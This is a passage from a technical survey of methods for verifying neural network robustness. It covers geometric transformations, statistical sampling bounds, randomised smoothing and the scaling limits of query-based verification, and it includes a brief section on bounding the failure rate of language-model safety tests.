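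This is easy to fix if K is valid. The verifier already stores the margin and size of every box, so it can calculate the lowest margin possible in any of them. In the example this is −0.1, so the verifier should return "unknown". Splitting boxes 2 and 3 into thirds takes four more queries. If the new margins are all at least 0.5, no third can contain a margin below 0.5 − 3 × 0.067 = 0.3, and the bound of 0.27 is proven.

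### GeoRobust's results

Wang and colleagues first tested one parameter at a time and compared GeoRobust with a grid search of 2,000 queries per image, which they treat as the ground truth. The two methods gave the same percentage of robust images in all five tests. On MNIST, both classified 98.2% of images as robust to rotations up to 50° and 99.2% as robust to scaling by up to 30%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 74.8% for rotations up to 10°, 66.4% for rotations up to 30° and 63.4% for scaling by up to 30%. GeoRobust used 244 queries on average and took less than a second per image.

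A grid search cannot prove robustness, so the percentage of robust images it reports is an upper bound. It is a good check for a single parameter, though. With 2,000 angles between −30° and 30°, it misses a failure only if the failure lies entirely within a 0.03° gap between tested angles. GeoRobust's agreement with the grid shows that it finds the failures an exhaustive search would find, with about an eighth of the queries.

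Wang and colleagues also report that GeoRobust outperforms earlier verifiers, including several based on random smoothing. For rotations up to 30° on CIFAR-10, DeepG, a white-box tool from 2019, proved only 10.6% of the images robust. But DeepG's figure is a lower bound on the true percentage, because it counts only images with a sound proof. GeoRobust's figure is an estimate of the true percentage, so it will usually be higher whichever tool is better.

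For ImageNet, they used a ResNet50 that classified 74% of the unchanged test images correctly. Rotations went up to 20°, scaling up to 10% and shifts up to 22.4 pixels in each direction:

| Allowed changes | Robust, GeoRobust | Robust, grid search | GeoRobust queries and time | Grid queries and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% | 58% | 667, 2.4 s | 2,000, 4.7 s |
| Rotation and scaling | 54% | 56% | 1,096, 3.8 s | 5,000, 12.1 s |
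| Rotation and shifts | 46% | 49% | 1,187, 4.1 s | 10,000, 29.3 s |
| All three | 46% | 46% | 1,295, 4.5 s | 100,000, 251.3 s |

GeoRobust's time rises only from 2.4 to 4.5 seconds as the number of parameters goes from one to four, mainly because its search stops long before it has covered the larger space. The grid is also a weaker check with four parameters. Spread evenly, 100,000 points give about 18 values for each parameter, so neighbouring angles are 2.3° apart and neighbouring shifts are 2.6 pixels apart. Agreement at 46% means neither method found more failures than the other at this level of detail.

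### Are larger and deeper networks more robust?

Since GeoRobust only queries the network, Wang and colleagues could run it on 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision Transformers with up to 300 million parameters. The largest took about ten seconds per image. They allowed all three kinds of change and concluded that networks with more parameters are more robust, and that adding layers helps more than making layers wider. Eight of the networks show how much support these claims have. The "attack" column appears to give the accuracy under the worst transformation found, and "verified" counts the images with a reported lower bound above zero:

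| Network | Parameters | Attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| gMLP | 19 million | 40.8% | 36.8% |
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| ResNet101 | 45 million | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ResNet152 | 60 million | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Wide ResNet50 | 69 million | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| Swin | 88 million | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT, large | 230 million | 65.6% | 58.2% |
| ViT, large | 300 million | 49.2% | 40.2% |

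The claim about size holds within some families. The large versions of BEiT and ViT, two kinds of vision Transformer, did better than their smaller versions. But across all 18 networks, the rank correlation between parameter count and verified accuracy is only 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The smallest network, gMLP, has nearly three times the verified accuracy of Swin, which is more than four times its size.

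The claim about depth rests mostly on ResNet50's low verified accuracy. ResNet101, with twice as many layers, scores 17 points higher, while the wider ResNet50 scores only 9 points higher. But the ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers are almost equal in the attack column. A ResNet50 also reached 46% under the same three changes in the comparison with grid search, although its weights or test images may have differed. If 46% is typical for this design, going from 50 to 101 layers adds only about two points.

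For 23% of the images, ResNet50 withstood every transformation found but did not get a positive lower bound. That gap depends on the steepest slope observed and the size of the best box, so differences in verified accuracy may reflect the search as much as the networks. The benchmark also includes one pair of networks with the same design, Inception v3 with and without adversarial training (training on attacked images). Adversarial training raised verified accuracy only from 24.2% to 27.0%, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it does little for geometric robustness.

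### One parameter instead of four

Later work on large networks also estimates its constants. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) presents H²V, which replaces a search over several parameters with a search along a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through the whole parameter box and passes close to every point. The margin then depends only on t, the position along the curve.

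This does not remove the cost of extra parameters. Along the curve, the margin m is no longer Lipschitz but satisfies a weaker condition named after Hölder,

|m(t) − m(t′)| ≤ C · |t − t′|^(1/n),

where n is the number of original parameters. With n = 4, moving along one ten-thousandth of the curve can cross about a tenth of the box, so a search still needs many queries to rule out a narrow dip. H²V refines an estimate of C as it runs.

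Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search may settle on a local minimum and then wrongly declare a network robust. They identify conditions under which the method is provably sound and add heuristics for other cases. They report no incorrect results on a large set of problems from the verification competition and SoundnessBench, a benchmark with planted counterexamples. They tested ResNets from ResNet34 to ResNet152, vision Transformers and large video classifiers.

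### DeepG bounds the pixels instead of the network

DeepG, a white-box approach from Balunović and colleagues, uses Lipschitz optimisation where a valid constant is easy to obtain. The value of a rotated pixel has a known formula, which gives a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on the network. DeepG uses this constant to bound every pixel's value over a range of angles, then passes the bounds to a standard verifier, which analyses the network.

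Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe DeepG's procedure in three steps. Suppose that, as an angle t runs from 0 to 1 in some unit, one pixel has the value

g(t) = |t − 0.4|.

DeepG first samples a few angles and fits a line below the sampled values, as close to them on average as possible. At t = 0, 0.5 and 1 the values are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. The horizontal line at 0.1 is one of the best fits, but it is not a valid lower bound because the pixel's value is 0 at t = 0.4.

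The second step computes a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the pixel's value and the line. Here it is 1. The third step uses this constant in the box-splitting method to find out how far the line may be above the true curve. With five intervals of half-width 0.1, the centres 0.3 and 0.5 give the lowest result:

(0.1 − 0.1) − 1 × 0.1 = −0.1.

DeepG lowers the line by this amount, to 0, which makes the bound valid for every angle, including those DeepG never sampled. It finds an upper line in the same way.

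Every pixel's lines depend on the same angle, so the verifier can still account for the pixels changing together. The proof is deterministic and is sound if the verifier is sound, but it requires the network's weights. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* uses DeepG for the opposite purpose, to prove that an adversarial image is still misclassified under a range of transformations.

### Two lines per pixel

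A single line fits a bent curve badly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines below each pixel's curve and takes the highest at every angle. In the example, the lines 0.4 − t and t − 0.4 together match the curve exactly. Batten and colleagues report that the gain is greatest for curves like this one, with a single sharp bend. With only two lines, the gain shrinks when a curve goes up and down several times.

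They tested the method on 50 MNIST images with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, using VENUS, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. For a network with two convolutional layers, using two lines per pixel raised the percentage of problems proved from 20% to 48% for rotations up to 10°, and from 0% to 32% for shifts. For a fully connected network with six layers of 256 units, neither version proved more than 2% of the problems.

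On the six-layer network, the extra lines led to many more counterexamples, such as 68% instead of 16% for shearing, which slants the image. But some of the reported counterexamples cannot be real. For a two-layer network under a smaller shear, VENUS reported counterexamples for 80% of the images with one line per pixel, and proofs for 26% with two lines. If both runs used the same 50 images, at least three of them have both a counterexample and a proof. This is probably because the solver looks for any pixel values within the bounds, including some that do not correspond to any sheared image.

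On one of DeepG's own MNIST networks, the piecewise method proved 92.9% of the images robust to rotations up to 30°, compared with 87.8% for DeepG. More than half of this gain came from the better verifier, VENUS, which reached 90.8% with only one line per pixel. On CIFAR-10, with small rotations and shears, nearly all of the gain from 54.2% to 66.0% came from the verifier.

### Super-DeepG splits the range more finely

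A verifier can also make single lines fit better by dividing the range of angles and proving each part separately. Batten and colleagues advise against using many small parts, because each needs its own bounds and its own call to the verifier. Cohen and colleagues favor many small parts because they run the computation on a graphics processor.

Their tool, Super-DeepG, changes two of DeepG's steps. First, to find the best line below a set of samples, it uses a formula to compute the best line through each sample and keeps the best overall, instead of solving a linear program for every pixel. This works because the best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move up. Second, it computes the correction using a fixed number N of equal intervals instead of repeated splitting. To match DeepG's precision at tolerance ε, N must be at least L × (width of the range) / (2ε),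 where L is the Lipschitz constant. For rotated digits L is at most 29 per radian, so a range of 1° and a tolerance of 0.001 require about 250 intervals. A processor can handle all pixels and intervals at once.

| Test | Certified, DeepG | Time, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 211 s | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 65% | 2,390 s | 65% | 7.58 s |
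| CIFAR-10, scaling | 69% | 248 s | 75% | 0.83 s |
| MNIST, shifts up to 1 pixel | 98% | 461 s | 98% | 1.34 s |

The headline speed-up of 526 comes from the first row. It is partly due to hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, more slowly than in its original paper. The percentages are more informative. On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues proved robustness for every image where a proof was possible, since only 98% of the unrotated images were classified correctly.

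On this task, Super-DeepG did better with many loose bounds than the piecewise method did with a few tight ones. With parts of 6°, the piecewise method certified 91% of the digits in 28 seconds per image, and Super-DeepG certified 86%. With parts of 1°, Super-DeepG certified 98% in 0.4 seconds per image. This advantage depends on having few parameters, because splitting each parameter into N intervals produces N² cells for shifts in two directions and N⁴ for four parameters.

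The networks in these tests are much smaller than GeoRobust's. Those for MNIST and CIFAR-10 have two or three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. The largest, for TinyImageNet, has five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and it classified 59% of the unchanged images correctly. It had not been trained for geometric robustness. On this network, Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations up to 5°, taking 3.7 seconds per image. It certified 36% for scaling and 48% for shearing. FGV, a faster tool that relies on intervals, ran out of memory on the rotations before it could certify more than 10%.

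### Moving the camera

When a camera turns to the side, the near edge of a traffic sign looks taller than the far edge. Rotating or scaling a flat image does not reproduce this effect. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the piecewise method to such changes of perspective. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface, and it has a closed formula in terms of the camera's position and orientation.

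The formula contains a division, which can break the Lipschitz condition. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the denominator for a pixel at horizontal distance a from the image centre is

f · cos ψ − a · sin ψ,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. It reaches zero when tan ψ = f/a. If f equals the width of the image, this happens for a pixel at the edge when ψ is 63°. For turns of a few degrees the denominator stays far from zero, and the formula gives a valid constant. The rest of the procedure is the same as in the piecewise method.

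Durand and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 89% and bounds up to 7% tighter than those of prior work. They used the method to find systematic weaknesses to changes of perspective in networks from the verification competition, and practical vulnerabilities to camera motion in a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) addresses a related problem in aviation and robotics, certifying the camera's position and orientation from an image, with all six parameters free.

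The proofs by Durand and colleagues apply to mostly flat scenes, such as signs, road markings and runways, seen through a lens with known distortion. The formula also holds for scenes with depth if the camera only turns. If the camera moves through such a scene, nearby objects shift against the background and may hide part of the sign, and the bounds do not cover the resulting images.

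## What can random sampling guarantee without a Lipschitz constant?

A verifier that can only send queries, and has no valid Lipschitz constant, can still bound how often a decision fails. It draws changed inputs at random from the perturbation set, independently of each other, and checks whether the network gives any of them a different class. The calculation that bounded the share of non-robust digits in a test set also works for random changes of a single image. Suppose no sample fails, and n is large enough that

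(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ.

The verifier can then state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is below p. For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this takes 2,995 samples. The sample count does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, and the verifier needs only the network's predicted labels.

### Why a rare failure may be an easy one to find

Adversarial examples may exist under such a bound, as the first section noted, and with many pixels they can even be easy to find. The earlier linear classifier has a maximum safe radius of 0.0026 in L-infinity, and its margin of 2 falls by 1 for each unit by which any of 784 pixels rises. Suppose every pixel can change by up to 0.01, nearly four times that radius. A simple calculation shows that raising all the pixels by 0.01 brings the margin down to −5.84. Random changes, however, mostly cancel out. By Hoeffding's inequality, changes drawn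 independently and uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01 lower the margin by 2 or more with a probability below one in 100 billion. Nearly 3,000 random samples, or even a billion, would almost certainly include no adversarial example.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that produced the samples, and each choice about how to sample gives the same network a different failure probability. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, face several such choices even for a plain L2 ball. They sample only the surface of the ball, because inputs further from the original are more likely to fail. For images, this choice matters less than how pixel limits are handled, since 99.96% of a 784-dimensional ball already lies in the outermost 1% of its radius. A black pixel cannot become darker, so a change drawn without regard to the limits will usually produce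 an impossible image. When a pixel is already at its limit, Downing and Bultan reverse the sign of any change that would push it past. When a pixel is only close to a limit, they either discard the sample or move the pixel back to the limit. Discarding keeps the sampling uniform but wastes many samples, while moving the pixel back finds more failures but makes the sampling non-uniform.

A bound on the failure probability in the test can carry over to use if there is a limit on how much more likely any set of changes is in use than in the test. If that limit is a factor of 20, a 0.1% bound becomes 2%. No such factor exists for an attacker, who puts all the probability on one input.

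### Multi-level splitting

Plain sampling is slow when failures are rare. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead uses multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951 that breaks one rare event into a sequence of fairly common ones.

The method draws, say, 10,000 random inputs, keeps the 1,000 with the lowest margins, and uses the highest margin among those as a threshold. It copies the kept inputs until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the perturbation set or raises the margin above the threshold. This spreads the copies roughly over the whole region below the threshold. The method then selects the lowest 1,000 again and repeats the process until the threshold reaches zero.

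Suppose the thresholds are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1, with 10% of each round's inputs falling below that round's threshold, and 30% of the inputs in the fourth round have a negative margin. The estimated failure probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003. Each further round lets the method estimate a probability ten times smaller, so the work grows with the number of zeros in the probability rather than with its inverse. The method requires access to the margins, which can't be computed from the network's output labels alone.

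Webb and colleagues tested splitting in 2018 on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. A complete verifier had already settled 500 properties of this network and found counterexamples to 172. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172. Plain sampling, with ten billion samples per property, missed the eight properties whose counterexamples were rarest, and took about three minutes per run, compared with three seconds for splitting. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

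A run that takes three seconds on one's own hardware can still require many queries. In the collision test, each of the 10,000 copies takes 1,000 steps per round, so one round can use up to ten million queries. That is fine for a tiny network but probably impractical through a paid interface.

A positive estimate comes with a counterexample, so it proves that the network is not robust. An estimate of zero proves much less, because if no failure exists, the thresholds never reach zero and the method has to be stopped at some point. In one experiment on MNIST digits, Webb and colleagues stopped when the estimate fell below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A cube half as wide as the perturbation set, placed in one of its corners, takes up only 10⁻²³⁶ of the set's volume, so the method could correctly return zero even if that cube were full of adversarial examples.

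The estimate can also be wrong. It is unbiased only if the random steps spread the copies perfectly, and the method can easily miss a narrow dip in a region where the margin is otherwise high, because it discards that region in the first rounds. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against using the technique because it appeared to lack the kind of formal guarantee that plain sampling gives.

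Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than the failure probability when there is an effective adversary. They argue that the failure probability is useful because it still distinguishes between networks after a verifier has found a counterexample for each. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) makes the same point and calls the measure statistical robustness.

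### Tests that stop early

Users often need to know only whether the failure probability is below a threshold, such as 1%. If the true value is 30%, a few dozen samples are enough to tell, so fixing a large sample in advance is wasteful. But stopping whenever the results look good invalidates the stated confidence. For example, zero failures in 2,995 samples or one failure in 4,740 would each support a bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence if the sample size were fixed in advance. A tester who plans for 2,995 samples but continues to 4,740 after seeing one failure will wrongly pass a network with a failure probability of 0.1% in 7.6% of cases instead of 5%.

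*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, which avoids this by dividing the permitted error among all the tests it might run. The user sets a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO starts with easy tests, such as whether the failure probability is far above θ, and narrows the gap only if those are inconclusive. At δ = 0.01, distinguishing a probability below 0.15 from one above 0.25 takes about 870 samples, while distinguishing 0.1 from 0.101 takes 4.6 million.

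Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needed 687 times fewer samples than direct estimation on MNIST networks with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, and 74 times fewer on ImageNet classifiers such as VGG16. The comparison favors PROVERO because the baseline's formula requires 55 million samples, while Hoeffding's inequality gives the same precision with 10.6 million.

Because of the tolerance η, a "yes" from PROVERO guarantees only that the failure probability is at most θ + η. In the MNIST test this bound is 0.0011, eleven times the stated threshold θ. The formula at the start of this section gives the same bound at 99% confidence with 4,185 samples if none of them fails, while PROVERO used about 80,000 on average. The extra samples make the answer reliable in both directions. A network with a failure probability just below 0.0001 would fail the simple test about a third of the time, because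 a single failing sample is enough, but PROVERO would pass it with 99% probability.

Baluta and colleagues also search for the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still answers "yes", and call it adversarial hardness. Across images, it correlates closely with the size of the smallest adversarial examples found by two standard white-box attacks (average correlations of 0.86 and 0.84). They suggest using it to compare networks without depending on any particular attack. Despite this correlation, adversarial hardness isn't a safe radius. In the linear classifier above, random changes reach a failure probability of 0.001 when each pixel may change by about 0.04, which is 16 times the maximum safe radius. Both numbers are proportional to the margin, so they correlate perfectly even though the hardness is 16 times too large.

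### PRoA and everyday changes

Failure probabilities make more sense when the changes occur at random in practice. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, give the example of a car's camera shaking on a bumpy road. Their tool samples rotations, shifts, scalings, blurs and changes of colour or brightness, and certifies an image if at most 5% of the changed versions fail.

PRoA uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that stays valid however the user decides when to stop. After n samples, the true share of successes lies within

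ε(n) = √((0.6 · log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/δ)/1.8) / n)

of the observed share. The term with the double logarithm is the price of looking at the results after every sample. PRoA continues until the whole interval lies on one side of 95%, or until it reaches a limit on the number of samples.

On ImageNet with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, PRoA certified 54% of images for a 50-layer ResNet under rotation, with an average of 5,820 samples and 16 seconds per image. Under blur it certified 17% and averaged only 2,420 samples, because images that fail often can be rejected quickly. Certifying an image takes more samples, since ε(n) drops to 5% only after about 6,900, even if none of them fail. A test with a sample size fixed in advance needs 449 samples for the same claim, but it gives no certificate if any of them fails.

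PRoA also counts a perturbation as a success only if every class's confidence changes by less than half of the top class's original lead over the runner-up. If the top two confidences are 90% and 5%, and a blur lowers the first to 45% while spreading the rest over many classes, the decision is the same. PRoA still counts a failure, because the 45-point drop exceeds half the lead, 42.5 points. This strict criterion keeps PRoA's certificates safe, but it makes rejections hard to interpret because the failures may include unchanged decisions.

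For the same ResNet under rotation, 57.8% of images were certified, at 99.99% confidence, to have a failure probability below 5%. Zhang and colleagues describe this figure as the share of images with a failure probability above 5%, which reverses their own definition. The 99.99% confidence applies to each image separately, so the chance that at least one certificate is wrong across the 500 test images could be as high as 5%.

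The 5% tolerance is large for a single parameter. In the CIFAR-10 test, images rotate by up to 35° in either direction, so an image could fail across 3.5° of that 70° range and still pass. An ordinarily trained network classified 26.9% of images correctly at every angle on a grid, while PRoA certified 32.0%. The grid is more informative for one angle, but sampling becomes attractive when there are too many parameters for a grid.

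### Randomised smoothing

The results so far bound how often random changes succeed. Randomised smoothing turns such a bound into a guarantee against every change within an L2 radius, by replacing the original classifier with a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the original network on them, and returns the most frequent class.

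Suppose the network gives class A to noisy copies of an input with probability p. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere within the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. (If the probability of the runner-up class is known to be smaller than 1 − p, the radius can be larger.)

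The proof asks which network would be the worst possible one. An attacker shifts the input by a distance r, and the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Among all networks that give A to 99% of the original cloud, the one that loses most from the shift is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to it. For this network, the share of A after the shift is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

For the worst-case network, the probability of A falls from 99% to 63% at r = 1, so A is still the most likely class. The probability reaches 50% at r = 1.16. Every other network with the same p gives A at least this probability at each radius. Because the worst-case network could exist, p alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

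The toy classifier from the first section is linear, so smoothing recovers its true radius. At the input (0.8, 0.25), the boundary is 0.28 away. With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of the input fall on the correct side of the boundary with probability Φ(0.56) = 71.2%, and the formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28.

The theorem needs no assumption about the original network, which can contain the narrow dip that defeats every other query-based method. Almost none of the noisy copies land in a narrow dip, so it hardly affects the vote. In effect, smoothing creates the missing Lipschitz constant. If p(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x is classified as A, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the network. The user chooses σ and therefore knows the constant.

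The verifier doesn't know p, so it picks a class, draws fresh noisy copies and computes a lower confidence bound on p. If the network assigns class A to all 688 copies, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The resulting certificate covers every point within 1.16, but there is a 0.1% chance that the samples were misleading. In the toy example, 1,000 samples would typically give a lower bound of about 0.69 at 95% confidence and a radius of 0.25 instead of 0.28.

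More samples increase the radius only a little. Doubling the radius of 1.16 at the same noise level requires a lower bound of 0.9999984, and so more than four million copies without an exception. Adding noise can enlarge the radius with fewer samples, but it badly degrades the image. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has about 150,000 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by about 194 in L2 distance, while the certified radius is only around 1.

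Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy images to cope with this. In 2019 they certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. At the noise level for the largest radius, the smoothed classifier was right on only 44% of unchanged images. No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time. The radii are small if an attacker may change every pixel, since an L2 radius of 0.5 spread evenly over all colour values lets each change by a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

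### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network may misclassify the unchanged image even when its majority vote over noisy copies of that image is correct. If a company certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the original network, because it needs one query per answer instead of hundreds, the certificate doesn't apply to what customers use. The smoothed classifier's output is also estimated from random samples, so in deployment it can occasionally return the wrong winner, and it has to abstain when the count is close.

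Ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly, and someone who can only query a model cannot retrain it on them. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) adds a second network that removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier. The certificate then covers the whole procedure of adding noise, denoising, classifying and voting.

The simplest denoiser learns to reproduce the clean image. A better one learns to make the classifier return the same class as for the clean image, but this takes gradients from the classifier. Salman and colleagues get around that by training the denoiser on other classifiers that they can read, and the result transfers to ones they can't. Their table for ImageNet shows how much of the loss this recovers:

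| ResNet-50 setup | Certified at L2 radius 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Denoiser, query access only | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| Denoiser, full access to the network | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| Network trained on noisy images | 52% | 39% | 29% |

Query access loses only about two percentage points compared with full access. The larger loss comes from leaving the classifier unchanged, and it grows with the radius. Salman and colleagues also wrapped four commercial image services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. Each certificate assumes that the service does not change between the count and use, which an outside user cannot check.

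The failure probability, unlike the minimum distance, also helps in choosing a classifier to smooth. Baluta and colleagues describe two classifiers. The first has a very large region of errors far from the input, and the second has a tiny one close to it. The first has the larger safe radius, but the second is the better starting point for smoothing because it misclassifies fewer noisy copies of the input.

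### Conformal reachable sets

Some properties concern many outputs at once, such as all the boxes and scores that an object detector returns. Users can check a reachable set of these outputs against any region they consider unsafe, whereas a count of failures covers only one definition of failure. NNV3's probabilistic mode builds such a set from samples, using a statistical method called conformal inference.

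The tool queries the network on random inputs from the perturbation set and trains a simpler surrogate model to imitate it. It then draws new inputs, called the calibration set, and records the difference between the surrogate's output and the network's on each. Finally, it computes the surrogate's reachable set and enlarges it by one of the largest recorded errors. If the surrogate's margin lies between 0.40 and 2.00 and the chosen error is 0.15, the enlarged range is 0.25 to 2.15. This range is entirely positive, so the tool reports the property as verified.

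The surrogate can be poor without making the guarantee false, since poor imitation leads to large errors and a larger set. Tumlin and colleagues state the guarantee on two levels. With 99.9% confidence in the calibration set, a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the enlarged set. They use 9,230 calibration inputs. This is exactly the number for which the second-largest error is enough, by the same counting as at the start of this section. A share p = 0.001 of inputs with larger errors would have to show up at most once in n samples, which happens with probability

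(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

and this first drops to 0.001 at n = 9,230. Using the largest error would take 6,905 inputs, but a single outlier would then determine the size of the set.

The surrogate is unnecessary for a single margin, because at least 99.9% of random inputs have a margin no lower than the second-lowest of 9,230 sampled margins, with the same confidence. The surrogate is useful when there are many outputs and the user wants a set that preserves how they vary together.

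In 2026, Tumlin and colleagues applied this mode to TinyYOLO, an object detector from the 2023 verification competition. They chose three of its 72 properties at random, with pixel changes of up to 1/255, and verified each in 111 to 132 seconds on a graphics processor. They present this as a feasibility test, and three properties are too few to show more than that. They also describe using the method on large networks that mark the lungs in X-ray images pixel by pixel, where exact analysis is infeasible.

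The running time depends on how long the network takes to evaluate an input, not on its number of unstable ReLUs. Memory still grows with the number of outputs, and each output constraint requires a linear program. Unlike NNV3's deterministic reachable sets, a reachable set built from samples may leave out the outputs of some inputs, and an attacker would look for those inputs. Tumlin and colleagues point out that one conformal step anywhere in an analysis makes the final verdict probabilistic.

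### Prompts instead of pixels

The counting argument also works for language models, whose answers are usually random. Baluta and colleagues allow randomised networks as long as no run depends on earlier ones, so each prompt has to start a new conversation. Suppose a tester has 200 questions and 50 introductory sentences, draws one of each at random for every prompt, and checks whether the answer contains a forbidden instruction. If none of 2,995 answers does, the failure probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

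This certificate covers prompts drawn evenly from those 10,000 combinations and sent to that version of the model with the same settings and hidden instructions. It does not extend to paraphrases, translations or longer conversations. It also does not show that all 10,000 prompts are safe, because ten of them could fail every time and together make up only 0.1% of the draws. Adding a random string of 20 tokens to each prompt makes the set of prompts vastly larger, but hardly makes the test stronger against an attacker who searches for one string that works.

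The guarantee also depends on how accurately the answers are checked. If an automated judge misses half of the forbidden answers, a bound of 0.1% on the failures it detects is a bound of 0.2% on the real ones. A model that meets the certified limit can also still fail when prompted many times. If it fails on 0.05% of such prompts, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer.

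Gaussian smoothing doesn't transfer as directly to language models, because its theorem assumes numerical inputs with added noise and distances measured in L2, while a prompt is a sequence of discrete symbols. A smoothed language model would need a different kind of noise, such as random word deletion, and a new theorem about which edits the model withstands.

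## Where do these methods stop scaling?

The number of random samples needed to bound the failure probability is the same whether one pixel can change or the whole image can. A verifier that uses queries to cover every point of the perturbation set needs many more queries for each extra pixel, even with a valid Lipschitz constant. A white-box verifier can let every pixel change at once, but it slows down as the perturbations can switch more of the network's units on or off.

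### How many queries a proof can take

Suppose n pixels can each take any value from 0 to 1 and every query returns the same small margin ε. To prove robustness, the verifier must rule out a cone-shaped dip between its queries that lowers the margin to zero. The margin changes by at most K per unit of distance, so the narrowest such dip has radius ε/K.

Now divide the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of 2ε/K. Each cube has room for one dip, and a query inside a dip rules out only that one. The number of cubes is

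(K/2ε)ⁿ,

so a verifier that makes fewer queries leaves at least one dip untouched. A network with that dip would have given the same answers. As in the first section, random queries do not get around this.

Leaving out the 2 gives the simpler order of magnitude (K/ε)ⁿ. For K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the two formulas give:

| Pixels | Cubes, (K/2ε)ⁿ | Order of magnitude, (K/ε)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
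| 3 | 125,000 | 1 million |
| 8 | 39 trillion | 10¹⁶ |

If the Lipschitz constant K is defined for L-infinity distance, an evenly spaced grid with one query at the centre of each cube is essentially enough. If K is defined for L2 distance, the corners of the cubes are too far from the centres. For n pixels, a grid that covers the corners takes up to n^(n/2) times as many queries, which is up to 4,096 times as many for eight pixels.

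In the earlier tests on ResNet50, the grid search classified about 400 images per second. At that speed, 39 trillion queries would take 3,100 years.

A flat margin is the worst case. If the margin instead rises at a steady rate in every direction from a single lowest point, the bound by Bachoc and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of K/ε, so a smaller tolerance adds few queries. The bound still grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

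GeoRobust's convergence theorem gives an upper bound with the same exponent, about (K/ε)ⁿ rounds to narrow the guaranteed gap to ε. The count of cubes is a lower bound on the work any query-based method needs, so a better rule for choosing queries cannot remove the exponent.

The DeepAgn paper reports exponential growth, as nested searches should produce. If every level makes q queries, n pixels take qⁿ queries. Even with only three queries per level, going from the seven values in DeepAgn's audio test to fourteen would multiply the time by 2,187, turning one minute into a day and a half.

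### How DeepGO finished eight pixels

DeepGO nevertheless completed 560 analyses of eight pixels each in the digit experiment, one for every combination of image, pixel group and network. The slope rule could explain how it finished them, but Ruan and colleagues do not report the number of queries or the values of K.

Suppose the network's confidence differs by Δ between the two ends of one pixel's range. With a safety factor η of 1.5, the slope rule estimates K as 1.5Δ. The low point of the saw-tooth is only Δ/4 below the lower of the two confidences, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the search stops immediately if Δ is at most 0.2.

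If this happened at every level, the search would take 2⁸ = 256 queries, one for each way of making the eight pixels black or white. That is plausible for the handwritten 0 in the earlier example. Its confidence varied by only about 26 percentage points in total, so most changes to a single pixel probably moved it by less than 20 points.

A fixed constant K would have required many more queries. For a flat confidence, K = 0.4 requires five queries per level, or 390,625 in total. The total rises to 43 million with K = 0.8 and about 8 × 10¹⁶ with K = 10. DeepGO could therefore finish only if K was very small. If it stopped after testing only black and white, it proved nothing about the grey values in between, unless someone had shown that the small K was valid.

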